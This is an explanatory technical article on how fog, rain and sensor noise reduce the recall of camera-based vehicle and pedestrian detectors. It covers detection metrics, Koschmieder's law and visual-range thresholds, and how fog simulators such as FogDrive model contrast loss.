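# How fog, rain and sensor noise defeat camera-based object detection, and how simulators model them

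## How a camera detector works and how its errors are counted

Camera-based object detection means finding objects such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights in an image and marking where each one is. A trained model, called the detector, draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class ("car") and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars rely on detectors to determine when to brake or steer. Detectors miss some objects even on a clear day, and they miss more in fog, in rain and in images with a lot of sensor noise, for different physical reasons in each case.

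Bad weather is common enough on the road to matter for camera detection. In *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?*, the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) reports an average of nearly 745,000 weather-related crashes a year in the United States from 2019 to 2023. These made up about 12% of all crashes, and 3,807 people a year died in them. The figures cover crashes in bad weather, whether or not the weather caused them, and reflect ordinary human driving, including on slippery roads.

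Much less evidence is available for camera systems. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust or mist. It also mentions further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The regulator upgraded the investigation in March 2026 and was still asking Tesla for data in July.

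### From light to boxes

A camera records each frame during an exposure that usually lasts some thousandths of a second. Light passes through the lens and frees electrons in a grid of pixels, and the camera converts the charge in each pixel into a number. A short exposure collects little light, so sensor noise (random variation that arises in the camera itself) makes up more of each number. A long exposure blurs moving objects and overexposes bright areas.

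Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so it measures only one colour. An image signal processor turns these raw measurements into a picture. *FreqAdapt* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in raw sensor data, describes the conventional order of steps. The processor first subtracts the sensor's dark level, corrects faulty pixels, fills in the two missing colours at every pixel and adjusts the colour balance. It then compresses the range of brightness to what a display can show (tone mapping) and sharpens edges. Many processors also smooth away noise during these steps.

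Engineers designed most of these steps to please human viewers, but the steps also affect what a detector can find. Tone mapping usually leaves 256 brightness levels per colour. If a distant grey car differs from the fog behind it by less than one level, the difference may vanish from the finished picture even though the raw data contained it.

The finished image goes to the detector, a neural network trained on thousands of images in which people or a simulator drew the correct boxes. Training adjusts the network's weights until its own boxes come close to the correct ones. On a new image, the network produces many candidate boxes, each with a score. Most detectors then discard near-duplicates, keeping only the highest-scoring box in each cluster. Many weather studies use a version of YOLO, a family of fast detectors that do all this in one pass over the image.

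A person, not the network, sets a confidence threshold, say 0.4, and the system ignores every box that scores below it. A "missed" car may therefore have no box at all, or an accurate box that scored 0.35. The score looks like a probability but should not be treated as one without checking it against real outcomes.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A predicted box rarely matches the true box exactly, so an evaluator needs a rule for when it is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1, boxes that do not overlap score 0, and many evaluations accept a box that scores at least 0.5.

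Suppose the true box is 40 pixels square and the detector's box is the same size but 6 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 34 × 40 = 1,360 pixels and together cover 1,840, so the IoU is 0.74 and the detector's box counts as a correct detection. The same 6-pixel shift with boxes 16 pixels square gives an IoU of 160/352, or 0.45. The evaluator then records both a miss and a false alarm, even though the detector found something there.

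Suppose a street has 10 real cars, and the detector reports 8 boxes above the threshold, 6 of which match a car.

- Recall, the share of real objects found, is 6/10 = 0.60. Four cars went unnoticed.
- Precision, the share of reported objects that are real, is 6/8 = 0.75. Two boxes were false alarms.

Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. Raising it tends to remove false alarms but also some of the real cars, and lowering it does the reverse. To get a score that does not depend on one threshold, evaluators sweep the threshold across its whole range. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes the procedure, which is to rank all boxes from most to least confident, compute precision and recall as each box is added, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. That area is the average precision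 (AP) for one class.

In the street above, suppose the eight boxes, from most to least confident, are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right. Precision is 1.0 for the first three cars found. The standard method assigns each recall level the highest precision reached at that level or any higher one, which gives 0.83 for the fourth and fifth cars and 0.75 for the sixth. Each car accounts for a tenth of the recall axis, so AP = 0.1 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.83 + 0.83 + 0.75) ≈ 0.54. The other four cars never received a box and contribute nothing, so AP could not have exceeded 0.6 under any ranking.

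Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. mAP@0.5 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, while mAP@0.5:0.95 averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The second version is stricter and gives a lower score for the same detector, so scores from two papers can't be compared without knowing which version each paper used.

Detectors with similar mAP can also make different kinds of errors. In *XWOD*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained several YOLO versions on real photographs of traffic in extreme weather. The medium-sized YOLOv8 and YOLOv26 models scored similarly, at 54.7% and 53.3% mAP@0.5. At the operating point that the benchmark reports, YOLOv8 had higher recall (54% against 48%) and YOLOv26 had higher precision (70% against 63%). This difference matters for emergency braking because YOLOv26 overlooks more road users, while YOLOv8 raises more false alarms.

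### Why distant objects are hard before any weather

The simplest model of a camera is a pinhole: light travels in straight lines through one point onto the sensor. By similar triangles, an object of height H at distance Z then appears with a height in pixels of

h = f × H / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. It follows from the image width W and the horizontal field of view: f = (W/2) / tan(field of view / 2).

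Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a synthetic dataset made with the driving simulator CARLA, gave their virtual car cameras 1,280 pixels wide with a 100° field of view. That makes f = 640 / tan 50° ≈ 537 pixels, and the formula gives these heights:

| Object | 10 m | 25 m | 50 m | 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, 1.7 m tall | 91 px | 37 px | 18 px | 9 px |
| Car, 1.5 m tall | 81 px | 32 px | 16 px | 8 px |

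Doubling the distance halves an object's height and width in the image, so the object keeps only a quarter of its pixels. The detector has to use those pixels to tell a pedestrian from a post, and it often has even fewer because many detectors shrink the image first. Chen and colleagues trained theirs at 640 × 640 pixels, and reducing a 1,280-pixel-wide frame to that width would leave the pedestrian at 50 m only 9 pixels tall. The 40-pixel and 16-pixel boxes in the IoU example above are roughly the sizes of this car at 20 m and 50 m. A small error in placing the box that doesn't affect whether the near car counts as detected can make the detection of the far one count as an error.

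With a narrower lens that has a 30° field of view and the same sensor, the pedestrian at 50 m would be about 81 pixels tall, but the camera would lose most of its view to the sides.

Small pedestrians are also common in the data. *Descriptor*, a 2026 paper on a road dataset from the sensor maker LYNRED, finds that more than 35% of the people annotated in the datasets it compares are at most 29 pixels tall. Based on NHTSA's braking rules, it also states that a car travelling at 100 km/h must detect a pedestrian at least 50 m away to stop in time. At that speed, the car covers 50 m in 1.8 seconds.

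### What mAP leaves out

A driver or an engineer wants to know at what distance the system first detects the pedestrian, and whether it then keeps detecting them. mAP measures neither, because its calculation does not include distance.

Suppose the ten cars in the worked example are at 10 m, 20 m and so on up to 100 m. One detector finds the nearest six. Another also finds six, including the one at 90 m, but misses the one at 20 m. The two have the same recall, precision and AP if their right and wrong boxes fall in the same order of confidence, but the second would be more dangerous to use in a car because it misses a nearby vehicle. The score also depends on which objects the annotators labelled, so a detector will usually score higher on a test set with labels out to 40 m than on one with labels out to 100 m.

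Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, tried to measure the distance directly. They recorded a red sedan and a dummy pedestrian on a test road in Virginia, from about 4 m to 250 m away, in dry and rainy conditions. For every image, they multiplied the IoU of the best box by its confidence. Their metric is the greatest distance at which this product has at least a chosen probability of exceeding a chosen threshold, and they average it over many choices of probability and threshold.

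The metric broadly agreed with the standard scores in 11 of the 16 experiments, but a higher AP did not always mean a longer average reliable distance. For the sedan on a rainy night, DyHead had the best AP (0.144, against 0.133 for GLIP, both on the strict 0.5:0.95 scale), but its average reliable distance was 21.5 m, against GLIP's 37.3 m. One car and one dummy are a narrow basis for ranking models, and an average over thresholds is not literally the distance at which a model first detects an object.

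Detections that flicker between frames make the problem worse. In a highway sequence from Jiang and colleagues, confidence in the car ahead stays above 0.9 at close range but swings widely beyond about 70 m, sometimes dropping to 0.24. With a threshold of 0.4, that car would appear and disappear from one frame to the next. Counting frames also hides this flicker. *Zephyron* (2026), a design study for a reconnaissance robot, proposes counting encounters as well as frames, by checking whether the system detected each object in time, with "in time" defined before the test begins.

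### Two ways weather can cause a miss

Weather can make a detector miss an object that is still visible in the image. A network trained on sunny photographs relies on strong colours, crisp edges and a dark shadow under each car. Fog washes these out, and the score may drop below the threshold even though a person would spot the car immediately in the same picture. This mismatch between the images a detector was trained on and those it is used on is called distribution shift.

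Weather can also cause information loss by removing the object from the data. If a car's pixels differ from the surrounding fog by less than the random variation in those pixels, no detector can reliably recover the car from that image.

Retraining on bad-weather images can correct distribution shift by teaching the network what cars look like in fog. Only a different measurement can help with information loss, because retraining and software that cleans up the image afterwards both work from the same recorded pixel values.

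In FogDrive, Panwar and colleagues rendered the same scenes clear and in three densities of fog, and trained a separate copy of one YOLO model on each condition. The copy trained on clear images found 62% of vehicles in clear scenes but only 25% in dense fog. The copy trained on dense fog found 59% of vehicles in dense fog, so most of the first copy's loss came from distribution shift, the difference between its training and test images.

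Panwar and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall to vehicles between 50 and 100 m away, because their dense fog has a visual range (the distance at which contrast falls to 5%) of about 50 m. This is plausible, but it is an inference, because their recall figures pool all distances. Recall can also exceed the clear-weather model's score in clear scenes, as the copy trained on moderate fog did when it reached 67% in moderate fog. Measured against that 67%, the shortfall in dense fog is 8 points rather than 3.

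A similar pattern appears with small drones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a detector trained on a mixture of clear and foggy images outperformed the same detector trained only on clear images at every fog level. Its recall still fell from 86% in the lightest fog to 65% at the seventh of ten levels. The experiment does not establish whether information loss caused this remaining drop. If retraining recovers a missed object, the information must have been in the image, but a miss that persists may mean either that the information is gone or that the training was not good enough. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the object's contrast with the noise in the recorded pixels.

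The way people label real photographs also affects the error count. The annotators for XWOD marked only objects they could confidently recognise and left out heavily obscured silhouettes. This is sensible for training, but a car completely hidden by fog is never labelled, so failing to detect it doesn't count as a miss. Recall on such a dataset will therefore understate information loss. FogDrive takes its labels from the simulator and keeps them identical in clear air and fog, so failing to detect a hidden car counts as a miss.

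Radar is the usual candidate for the different measurement. Yan and Bengtsson (2026), in *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions*, explain that radar waves are millimetres to centimetres long and scatter much less than light does from particles far smaller than the radar wavelength. Fog droplets measure thousandths of a millimetre. However, radar produces a coarser picture, in which two people standing close together may appear as one.

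Adding another sensor also doesn't guarantee a large improvement. When Panwar and colleagues added simulated radar to a system with a camera and a laser scanner, mAP for 3D boxes in dense fog rose only from 0.655 to 0.663, a smaller gain than in lighter fog. Their radar faced forward and covered less than half of the labelled vehicles, which may partly explain the small gain.

A longer exposure, several frames added together or a narrower lens can also count as a different measurement, because each changes the light the camera collects from the object. Driving closer can count too, provided the car is moving slowly enough to stop before reaching the object once it appears.

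## Fog, contrast and visual range

Driving closer to a car in fog helps a camera see it, partly because light from the car then passes fewer water droplets on its way to the lens. Each droplet scatters some of the light that hits it in new directions, so less of the car's light reaches the camera. The droplets also scatter daylight into the lens, and this added light, called airlight, makes the car look paler.

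Fog droplets are large compared with the wavelength of visible light, so they scatter red, green and blue about equally, which makes fog look grey. Air molecules are much smaller and scatter blue light most, which makes a clear sky look blue. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, compared the colours of the airlight in more than 2,000 daytime photographs of real fog from two datasets. In one dataset, the average brightness of the airlight was the same in all three colours to within 0.3%. In the other, blue was about 4% brighter than red. A single scattering rate for all colours is therefore a reasonable approximation, although some researchers have argued for a separate rate per colour.

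### Deriving Koschmieder's law

The extinction coefficient β is the rate at which air removes light from a straight path. Extinction includes both scattering and absorption, but absorption is often negligible in natural fog, according to WMO's *Measurement of Visibility*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization. With β = 0.03 per metre, one metre of fog removes about 3% of the light passing through it. The next metre removes 3% of what is left, and so on. The fraction that survives a distance d is the transmission:

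t = exp(−βd)

The airlight builds up along the same path. If daylight illuminates the fog evenly between the camera and the object, a thin slice of fog at distance x, with thickness Δx, scatters an amount βAΔx of light towards the camera, where A is a constant brightness. The fog between the slice and the camera dims this light by a factor of exp(−βx). Adding up all the slices from the camera to the object gives A(1 − exp(−βd)), which is A(1 − t).

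If no object blocks the view, t falls practically to zero along the line of sight and the camera receives A, so the constant A is the brightness of the foggy horizon.

Let J be the brightness that the object would have in clear air. The brightness I that reaches the camera is the object's surviving light plus the airlight:

I = J·t + A(1 − t)

This is Koschmieder's law, derived in 1924. *Visual Range* (Douglas, 1977), a review for the US National Bureau of Standards, notes that Bouguer had worked out by 1758 how air reduces the contrast of a dark object.

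Contrast against the horizon is the difference in brightness between object and horizon, divided by the brightness of the horizon. Subtracting A from both sides of the law gives I − A = (J − A)·t. Dividing by A then gives

C = C₀ × exp(−βd)

where C₀ is the contrast the object would have in clear air. Fog multiplies that contrast by t, whatever the object's own brightness.

Take a dark car with J = 0.10 in front of a horizon with A = 0.80, on a scale where 1 is the brightest light the camera can record. At β = 0.03 per metre, the law gives these values:

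| Distance | Contrast left | Brightness of the car | Difference from the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 25 m | 47% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 50 m | 22% | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.77 | 0.03 |

The dark car looks brighter with distance because airlight replaces the light from the car. Most of this airlight comes from close to the camera, and in this fog the nearest 23 m produce half of the horizon's brightness.

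### Visual range and its two thresholds

Visual range reduces the density of fog to a single distance. It is the distance at which the contrast of a black object against the horizon falls to a fixed threshold, ε. A black object has C₀ = −1, so the size of its contrast is simply exp(−βd). Setting this equal to ε and solving for the distance gives

V = ln(1/ε) / β

With a 5% contrast threshold, ln(1/0.05) is 2.996, so V ≈ 3.0/β. With a 2% threshold, ln(1/0.02) is 3.912, so V = 3.912/β. Fog with β = 0.03 per metre therefore has a visual range of 100 m at the 5% threshold and 130 m at the 2% threshold.

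Machine vision papers use both thresholds. Mohamed and Huang use 5%, as does *Into the Fog* (Kirillova, Mirza and colleagues, 2024), a study of tracking people through simulated fog. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) uses 2%. If a paper gives only "visibility 100 m", β could be 0.030 (with the 5% threshold) or 0.039 (with the 2% threshold). An object 50 m away keeps 22% of its contrast in the thinner fog and 14% in the denser fog, so two test sets with the same visibility label can differ greatly in contrast.

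*Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (Mots'oehli, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula for a 5% contrast threshold at a visibility of 100 m, but gives the extinction coefficient as about 0.0375 per metre instead of 0.030. A value of 0.0375 would correspond to a visibility of 80 m at the 5% threshold, or 104 m at a 2% threshold.

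The names for these distances are also inconsistent. Douglas uses "meteorological range" for the 2% distance and "meteorological optical range" for the 5% distance, but the American Meteorological Society's *Meteorological range* defines "meteorological range" with a 5% threshold. Publishing β itself is the only safe way to avoid this ambiguity.

Koschmieder took his 2% contrast threshold from Helmholtz's work on photometry, and Douglas found no indication that any field experiment supported it. People looking through real fog need more contrast, particularly to recognise an object rather than just notice it. In 23 observations in fog during the 1940s, an observer could just detect a mark at 1.09 times the distance at which its shape became recognisable. From this ratio and a recognition threshold of 5.5%, Douglas calculated a detection threshold of 4.1%.

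Individual observations vary much more than that. WMO cites about 1,000 measurements with ten young airmen, whose contrast thresholds averaged 3.3% but ranged from below 1% to above 20%. At β = 0.03, thresholds of 1% and 20% correspond to distances of 154 m and 54 m. Meteorologists have agreed on 5% as a useful standard, but objects do not disappear at that contrast for everyone.

Meteorologists also define fog by visibility. WMO's *Fog as seen from aircraft* sets the limit at a horizontal visibility of less than 1,000 m, so β is above about 0.003 per metre at the 5% threshold, or 0.0039 at 2%. Fog at this limit hardly affects a camera at ordinary braking distances, because an object 50 m away keeps 86% of its contrast. In the dense fog of the FogDrive dataset, where the visual range is about 50 m, β is about 0.06 and the same object keeps 5%. Fog can therefore vary at least twentyfold in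 density.

### Visual range is not detection range

A detector's detection range is the distance at which it can find a particular kind of object. It depends on the fog, the object's size and colour, the background, the camera and the detector's training. In FogDrive, training on images of dense fog instead of clear images more than doubled the share of vehicles found in dense fog at the same visual range.

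Visual range assumes a target large enough that its size does not limit the observer. The WMO recommends objects that span at least half a degree, since smaller ones disappear at shorter distances. In FogDrive's camera, half a degree near the centre of the image covers about 5 pixels, and a pedestrian 100 m away would be about 3 pixels wide. In clear air, a person with normal eyesight might recognise that pedestrian, but a detector could still fail.

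A camera can record contrast below the human threshold, so it can register objects beyond the visual range. If the horizon has a brightness level of 200 out of 255 and levels are proportional to light, a difference of one level is a contrast of 0.5%. A black object has that contrast at 177 m when β is 0.03 per metre. Sensor noise usually hides such a small difference in a single pixel, so the usable distance depends on the noise as well as the fog, and detection is not assured even within the visual range.

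Whether a given visual range impairs recognition also depends on the object's distance. Fauzan and Surya added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to name an object inside a red box. Accuracy stayed close to its clear-weather value down to a visual range of 62.5 m and fell to chance between 15.6 m and 3.9 m. This does not mean that a car camera would be adequate at a visual range of 60 m, because the objects were large, half of the scenes had a median depth of less than 13.8 m, and the red box marked each object's location.

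### A white van, a grey coat and a tail lamp

Real road users are rarely black objects seen against the horizon. For an object of any other brightness, contrast falls to the threshold at a distance of ln(|C₀|/ε)/β. Douglas gives values of C₀ from −1 for a black object, through zero for a grey object that blends with the sky, up to about 5 for a white object in direct sunlight. The table applies this section's formulas to several objects in fog with β = 0.03 per metre, using a 5% threshold for all except the lamps.

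| Object | Contrast in clear air | Distance at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Black object against the horizon | −1 | 100 m |
| White object in direct sunlight | 5 | 154 m |
| Side of a white van, 10% brighter than the horizon | 0.1 | 23 m |
| Grey coat, 20% darker than the horizon | −0.2 | 46 m |
| Grey coat, 20% darker than a hedge just behind it | −0.2 | 19 m |
| 10-candela lamp at twilight | n/a | 188 m |
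| 10-candela lamp in daylight | n/a | 86 m |

A white van can be the easiest or the hardest vehicle to see in fog, depending on the light. In direct sunlight it is visible from further away than a black car, but under an even grey sky its side may almost match the fog. For the same reason, WMO advises weather observers against using a white house as a visibility mark and recommends dark trees. The van's dark tyres and windows may remain visible well after its side panels have faded, leaving a detector to recognise the van from a few separate dark patches.

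The pedestrian in grey has little contrast to lose, and the background makes matters worse. When a hedge stands directly behind the pedestrian, fog adds the same airlight to both. Their difference shrinks by t as before, but the hedge also gets brighter, so the difference becomes an even smaller share of the background's brightness. With B as the background's brightness in clear air, the contrast is

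C = C₀ / [1 + (A/B) × (1/t − 1)]

Douglas puts the brightness of grass at 0.2 to 0.3 times that of the horizon on an overcast day. If the ratio for the hedge is 0.25, the coat's contrast falls to the 5% threshold at 19 m, less than a fifth of the visual range. A driver who hears "visibility 100 m" on the radio could easily expect to see this pedestrian from much farther away.

A red jacket exactly as bright as the fog has no brightness contrast, but it still has some colour contrast, which can help a detector find it. Fog mixes every colour with the same grey, so the difference between the jacket's red and green values is also multiplied by t. The formula for visual range leaves out colour contrast because it deals only with brightness.

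A lit tail lamp needs a different formula because it produces its own light and looks like a point from far away. Allard's law gives the light that arrives from a lamp of intensity S:

E = S × exp(−βd) / d²

The lamp is visible as long as E exceeds the least light an observer can notice. When the visual range is 100 m, a 100-candela lamp, roughly an ordinary 100-watt bulb, is just visible at 250 m in twilight and 345 m in complete darkness, according to WMO's tables. A 10-candela lamp is visible up to about 188 m in twilight. In daylight the eye needs far more light to notice a lamp. With a daylight threshold of 0.0001 lux, which Douglas takes from a small number of field observations, the 10-candela lamp is visible only up to 86 m, less than the visual range of a black object.

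These figures are for human eyes, whereas a camera's threshold depends on exposure and noise. Even when a car's tail lamps are visible, a detector trained mostly on complete cars may not draw a box around two red dots.

Visibility figures attached to camera footage may be based on a different kind of target from those a detector must find. In *Expressway visibility estimation based on image entropy*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2018) asked 36 people to view surveillance videos of a foggy Chinese expressway on a monitor and mark the furthest visible point, with the road surface serving as the black object. Their answers reasonably measure how far the road is visible on that screen, but a detector's range for grey coats or white vans could be very different.

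### Where the uniform-fog model breaks down

Koschmieder's law assumes that β is the same everywhere and that daylight illuminates the whole path evenly. Douglas considers it general enough for practical work on the visibility of objects in daylight, but several common situations on the road violate its assumptions.

When fog density varies, the sum of β over every metre of the path replaces the product βd. For example, 100 m of road ahead of the camera might be clear except for a bank of fog between 40 m and 60 m, where β is 0.15 per metre. The average β over the 100 m is 0.03, as in the worked example. Yet a car at 39 m keeps all its contrast and a car at 61 m keeps only 5%, whereas uniform fog would leave them with 31% and 16%. The reading from a roadside visibility sensor could vary widely depending on where it stands.

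Kirillova and colleagues imitate patchy fog by multiplying β by a random cloud-like texture, and Mots'oehli and colleagues use a similar method. The texture gives each pixel its own fog density, but that density stays constant along the pixel's line of sight. The method can therefore make the left side of a picture foggier than the right, but it can't place a bank of fog between two cars in the same direction. Kirillova and colleagues also use one texture for a whole video, so the patches move with the camera. The 48 people in their user study found patchy fog more realistic than uniform fog in videos, but fog can look realistic without having the right contrast at each distance. Mohamed and Huang describe FoHIS, which varies density in three dimensions and with height above the ground.

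At night there is no evenly bright sky to supply the airlight. Headlamps light the fog immediately in front of the car most strongly, so the veil depends on the position and shape of the beams. For an unlit object, the fog weakens both the headlamp beam on its way out and the reflected light on its way back. At β = 0.03 and a distance of 50 m, 5% of the light remains after the round trip, and the spreading of the beam reduces it further. By day, the object's light makes only one trip through the fog, and 22% remains.

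Night also makes it hard to choose A. Programs that add fog to a photograph often estimate A from the brightest pixels, but these may belong to a white car or a street lamp. Kirillova and colleagues take the darkest value in each small patch of the image and estimate A from the brightest tenth of those values. They report promising results for night scenes. However, their formula still uses one value of A for the entire image, while fog on a real street is bright under each lamp and dark between lamps.

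**Multiple scattering.** The derivation of Koschmieder's law treats an object's light as lost once a droplet deflects it. In reality, droplets deflect much of the light by only a small angle, and some of it reaches the camera after one or more further deflections. This light arrives from a slightly different direction and lands on neighbouring pixels, which produces a halo around a lamp. In thick fog it can also blur the outline of a car, whereas Koschmieder's law makes the outline fainter but leaves it sharp.

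Radiative transfer models avoid this simplification by calculating how much light travels in each direction at each point in the scene. Mohamed and Huang rejected this approach for their simulator because it needs a lot of memory and computing time. They had 270,000 training images to process, so the choice is understandable, but their simulated fog lacks halos and blur.

The fog formula applies to amounts of light, but pixel values in an ordinary image file are not proportional to light. The standard encoding, sRGB, gives dark tones a larger share of the 256 levels than a linear scale would. A simulator therefore has to convert the image to linear values, add the fog and convert it back, as Fauzan and Surya do. Mots'oehli and colleagues instead apply the formula directly to the stored values from 0 to 255.

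The order makes a visible difference. Suppose a very dark car, with J = 0.05, is 50 m away in fog with β = 0.03 and A = 0.80. Adding the fog to linear values puts the car at level 208 and the horizon at 231, a difference of 23 levels. Adding it to the stored values puts the car at 194, which is 37 levels below the horizon. The second method gives the car about 60% more contrast than it should have, so detecting it would be easier than the stated visibility implies. In real cameras, automatic exposure and tone mapping may also stretch or compress the contrast in the finished picture.

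Simulating fog on an ordinary photograph requires a distance for every pixel, which another neural network usually has to estimate. The remaining contrast t depends on fog density β multiplied by distance d, so a 15% error in distance has the same effect as a 15% error in fog density. For a car 50 m away at β = 0.03 per metre, an error of that size would shift the remaining contrast from 22% to as low as 18% or as high as 28%.

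Mohamed and Huang compared two ways of estimating depth: Marigold-DC, which fills the gaps between laser-scanner measurements, and Depth Pro, which uses only the photograph. On a standard road dataset, the typical error was 1.9 m for Marigold-DC and 3.9 m for Depth Pro. They chose Depth Pro despite its larger error because Marigold-DC placed parts of the sky only 40 to 50 m away, so the simulated fog left the sky clear behind cars that had faded. Depth Pro placed the sky kilometres away, where its exact distance no longer matters.

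Mots'oehli and colleagues had only cheap dashcam footage and no depth measurements, so they assumed that distance increases steadily from zero at the bottom of the image to 160 m at the top. This roughly fits an empty road but fails for anything tall. If the roof of a lorry 10 m ahead appeared a quarter of the way down the image, it would be treated as 120 m away. With β = 0.03, its contrast would fall to 3% instead of 74%, and the top of the lorry would vanish while its wheels stayed clear.

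A depth map can also get relative distances right but their scale wrong. Kirillova and colleagues use a network that estimates which parts of a scene are further away, but not their distances in metres, and they warn that without known reference points the simulated fog may not match its stated visibility. Fauzan and Surya face the same problem with their photographs. If all their distances were twice the true values, every visual range they report would also be twice the true value, and the models' accuracy would have collapsed in fog about twice as dense as reported.

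## What fog does to a trained detector

A driving simulator stores the exact distance of every pixel, so fog added to its images avoids the depth errors that affect fog added to photographs. To build FogDrive, Panwar and colleagues recorded 666 drives of 20 seconds each in six CARLA towns, half by day and half by night, and applied Koschmieder's law to the rendered images instead of using CARLA's own fog. The three fog levels use β values of 0.018, 0.030 and 0.060 per metre, giving visual ranges of about 165, 100 and 50 m at the 5% threshold.

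The clear and foggy versions of each scene are paired frames that differ only in the fog, so the fog must cause any change in a detector's score between them. Recordings of real fog rarely allow this comparison because the light and traffic usually change along with the weather.

### Detection at three fog densities

For their two-dimensional experiment, Panwar and colleagues took a medium-sized YOLOv8 model already trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained it further on clear FogDrive images. They then tested it on 7,188 frames from the front and left cameras at each fog level. The detector had to find passenger cars, trucks, and larger vehicles such as vans. FogDrive has no labels for pedestrians or cyclists.

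They trained three more copies with the same settings, one on each fog level, and tested each only on the level it was trained on.

| Test images | Clear-trained: mAP@0.5 | Precision | Recall | Fog-trained: mAP@0.5 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.692 | 0.808 | 0.623 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Light fog, 165 m | 0.561 | 0.818 | 0.558 | 0.693 | 0.826 | 0.638 |
| Moderate fog, 100 m | 0.459 | 0.775 | 0.440 | 0.716 | 0.773 | 0.673 |
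| Dense fog, 50 m | 0.272 | 0.689 | 0.253 | 0.647 | 0.851 | 0.591 |

The clear-trained detector loses 19% of its mAP in light fog, 34% in moderate fog and 61% in dense fog. Most of the loss is in recall. Out of 1,000 vehicles, the detector would find roughly 623 in clear images, with 148 false alarms, and 253 in dense fog, with 114 false alarms. These counts are approximate because the published figures are averages over three classes. The detector raises fewer false alarms in fog, and its precision drops only because correct detections fall faster.

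The rest of a driving system can't easily detect a missed car, because the detector's output is the same as for an empty road. An empty output can also be correct, since about a fifth of FogDrive's front-camera frames contain no labelled vehicle.

A detector in a real car might lose even more recall. By default, the YOLO software reports precision and recall at the confidence threshold that best balances them on each test set. A car with one fixed threshold, chosen in clear weather, would also discard boxes whose scores fell below that threshold because of fog.

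### How much of the loss was distribution shift

In dense fog, the detector trained on clear images scores 0.420 mAP lower than it does in clear weather. The detector trained on dense fog recovers 0.375 of that loss, or 89%, on the same images. Distribution shift therefore caused that share of the loss, and only the remaining 0.045 could be due to information lost in the fog.

There is no shortfall in light and moderate fog, which fits the explanation that the shortfall comes from vehicles beyond the visual range. FogDrive's labels extend only to 100 m, so when the visual range is 100 m or more, even the furthest labelled vehicle keeps at least 5% of its contrast.

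Suppose a dark car differs from the horizon by 150 brightness levels out of 255 in clear air, and the fog formula acts directly on the stored pixel values. The table shows how many levels of difference remain in fog.

| Fog | Car at 50 m | Car at 75 m | Car at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (β = 0.018) | 61 | 39 | 25 |
| Moderate (β = 0.030) | 33 | 16 | 7 |
| Dense (β = 0.060) | 7 | 2 | 0.4 |

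Rounding each pixel to a whole number usually erases a difference of 0.4 levels, so in dense fog the car at 100 m is lost from the image file and no detector can recover it. A car at 60 m still differs from the horizon by about 4 levels. That is below the 5% threshold, but the fog step adds no sensor noise to hide it, and a detector trained on such images may learn to use this difference. This may partly explain why the shortfall is so small even though half of the labelled range lies beyond the visual range.

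The labels may be another reason. FogDrive labels a vehicle only if at least five points from a simulated laser scanner land on it. Panwar and colleagues checked the labels against CARLA's record of which pixels belong to vehicles. Up to about 40 m, more than 99% of visible vehicles had a label, but between about 70 and 100 m only 72% did. Many of the vehicles that dense fog hides completely were never counted.

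The scores for each class do not fit the visibility explanation neatly. For passenger cars, the dense-fog detector has a higher AP in dense fog (0.867) than the clear-trained detector has in clear images (0.839). The whole shortfall comes from trucks (0.498 to 0.400) and large vehicles (0.740 to 0.674). If fog only hid everything beyond a certain distance, AP for the smaller passenger cars should have fallen at least as much.

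The labelled trucks may have been further away on average, because a truck reflects five laser points at distances where a car does not. The difference could also be due to chance, since the 7,188 test frames come from only about 20 drives and trucks make up 15% of the labelled vehicles. Recall broken down by distance would help decide between these explanations.

The fog-trained detectors may also have had an easier task. Panwar and colleagues suggest that the score is higher in moderate fog (0.716) than in clear images because fog simplifies the picture by fading the background's texture and colour. Missing labels could contribute, because a correct box around an unlabelled distant car counts as a false alarm, and detectors draw fewer of these boxes in fog.

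If dense fog brings the same advantages, the shortfall of 0.045 is what remains after the gain from simpler images partly offsets a larger loss from missing information.

### What uniform synthetic fog cannot prove

The 89% figure applies to one kind of simulated fog. The same formula produced the training fog and the test fog, and each fog-trained detector was tested at exactly the density it was trained on. The formula leaves out patchy density, halos, blur and water on the lens. It also assumes daylight, but the published scores combine day and night scenes.

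Real fog could therefore remove more information than FogDrive suggests. Sensor noise alone would hide differences of a few brightness levels. Panwar and colleagues also report only one score per condition, with no spread over repeated training runs, so a gap of 0.045 could be partly due to random variation in training.

Other experiments suggest that a detector does not need to train on exactly the right density. Mohamed and Huang added fog to photographs from the Waymo Open Dataset, which test cars recorded on public roads. They trained one detector only on fog with a visual range of 150 m and another on a mixture from 50 to 300 m. In the 150 m fog, the two had almost the same mAP, 0.3191 and 0.3193. A detector trained and tested on the clear photographs scored about 0.335, so both fog-trained detectors came within 5% of the clear-weather score in this fairly light fog. This result agrees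 with FogDrive. The photographs contain real camera noise, but Mohamed and Huang added the fog after the camera had recorded them.

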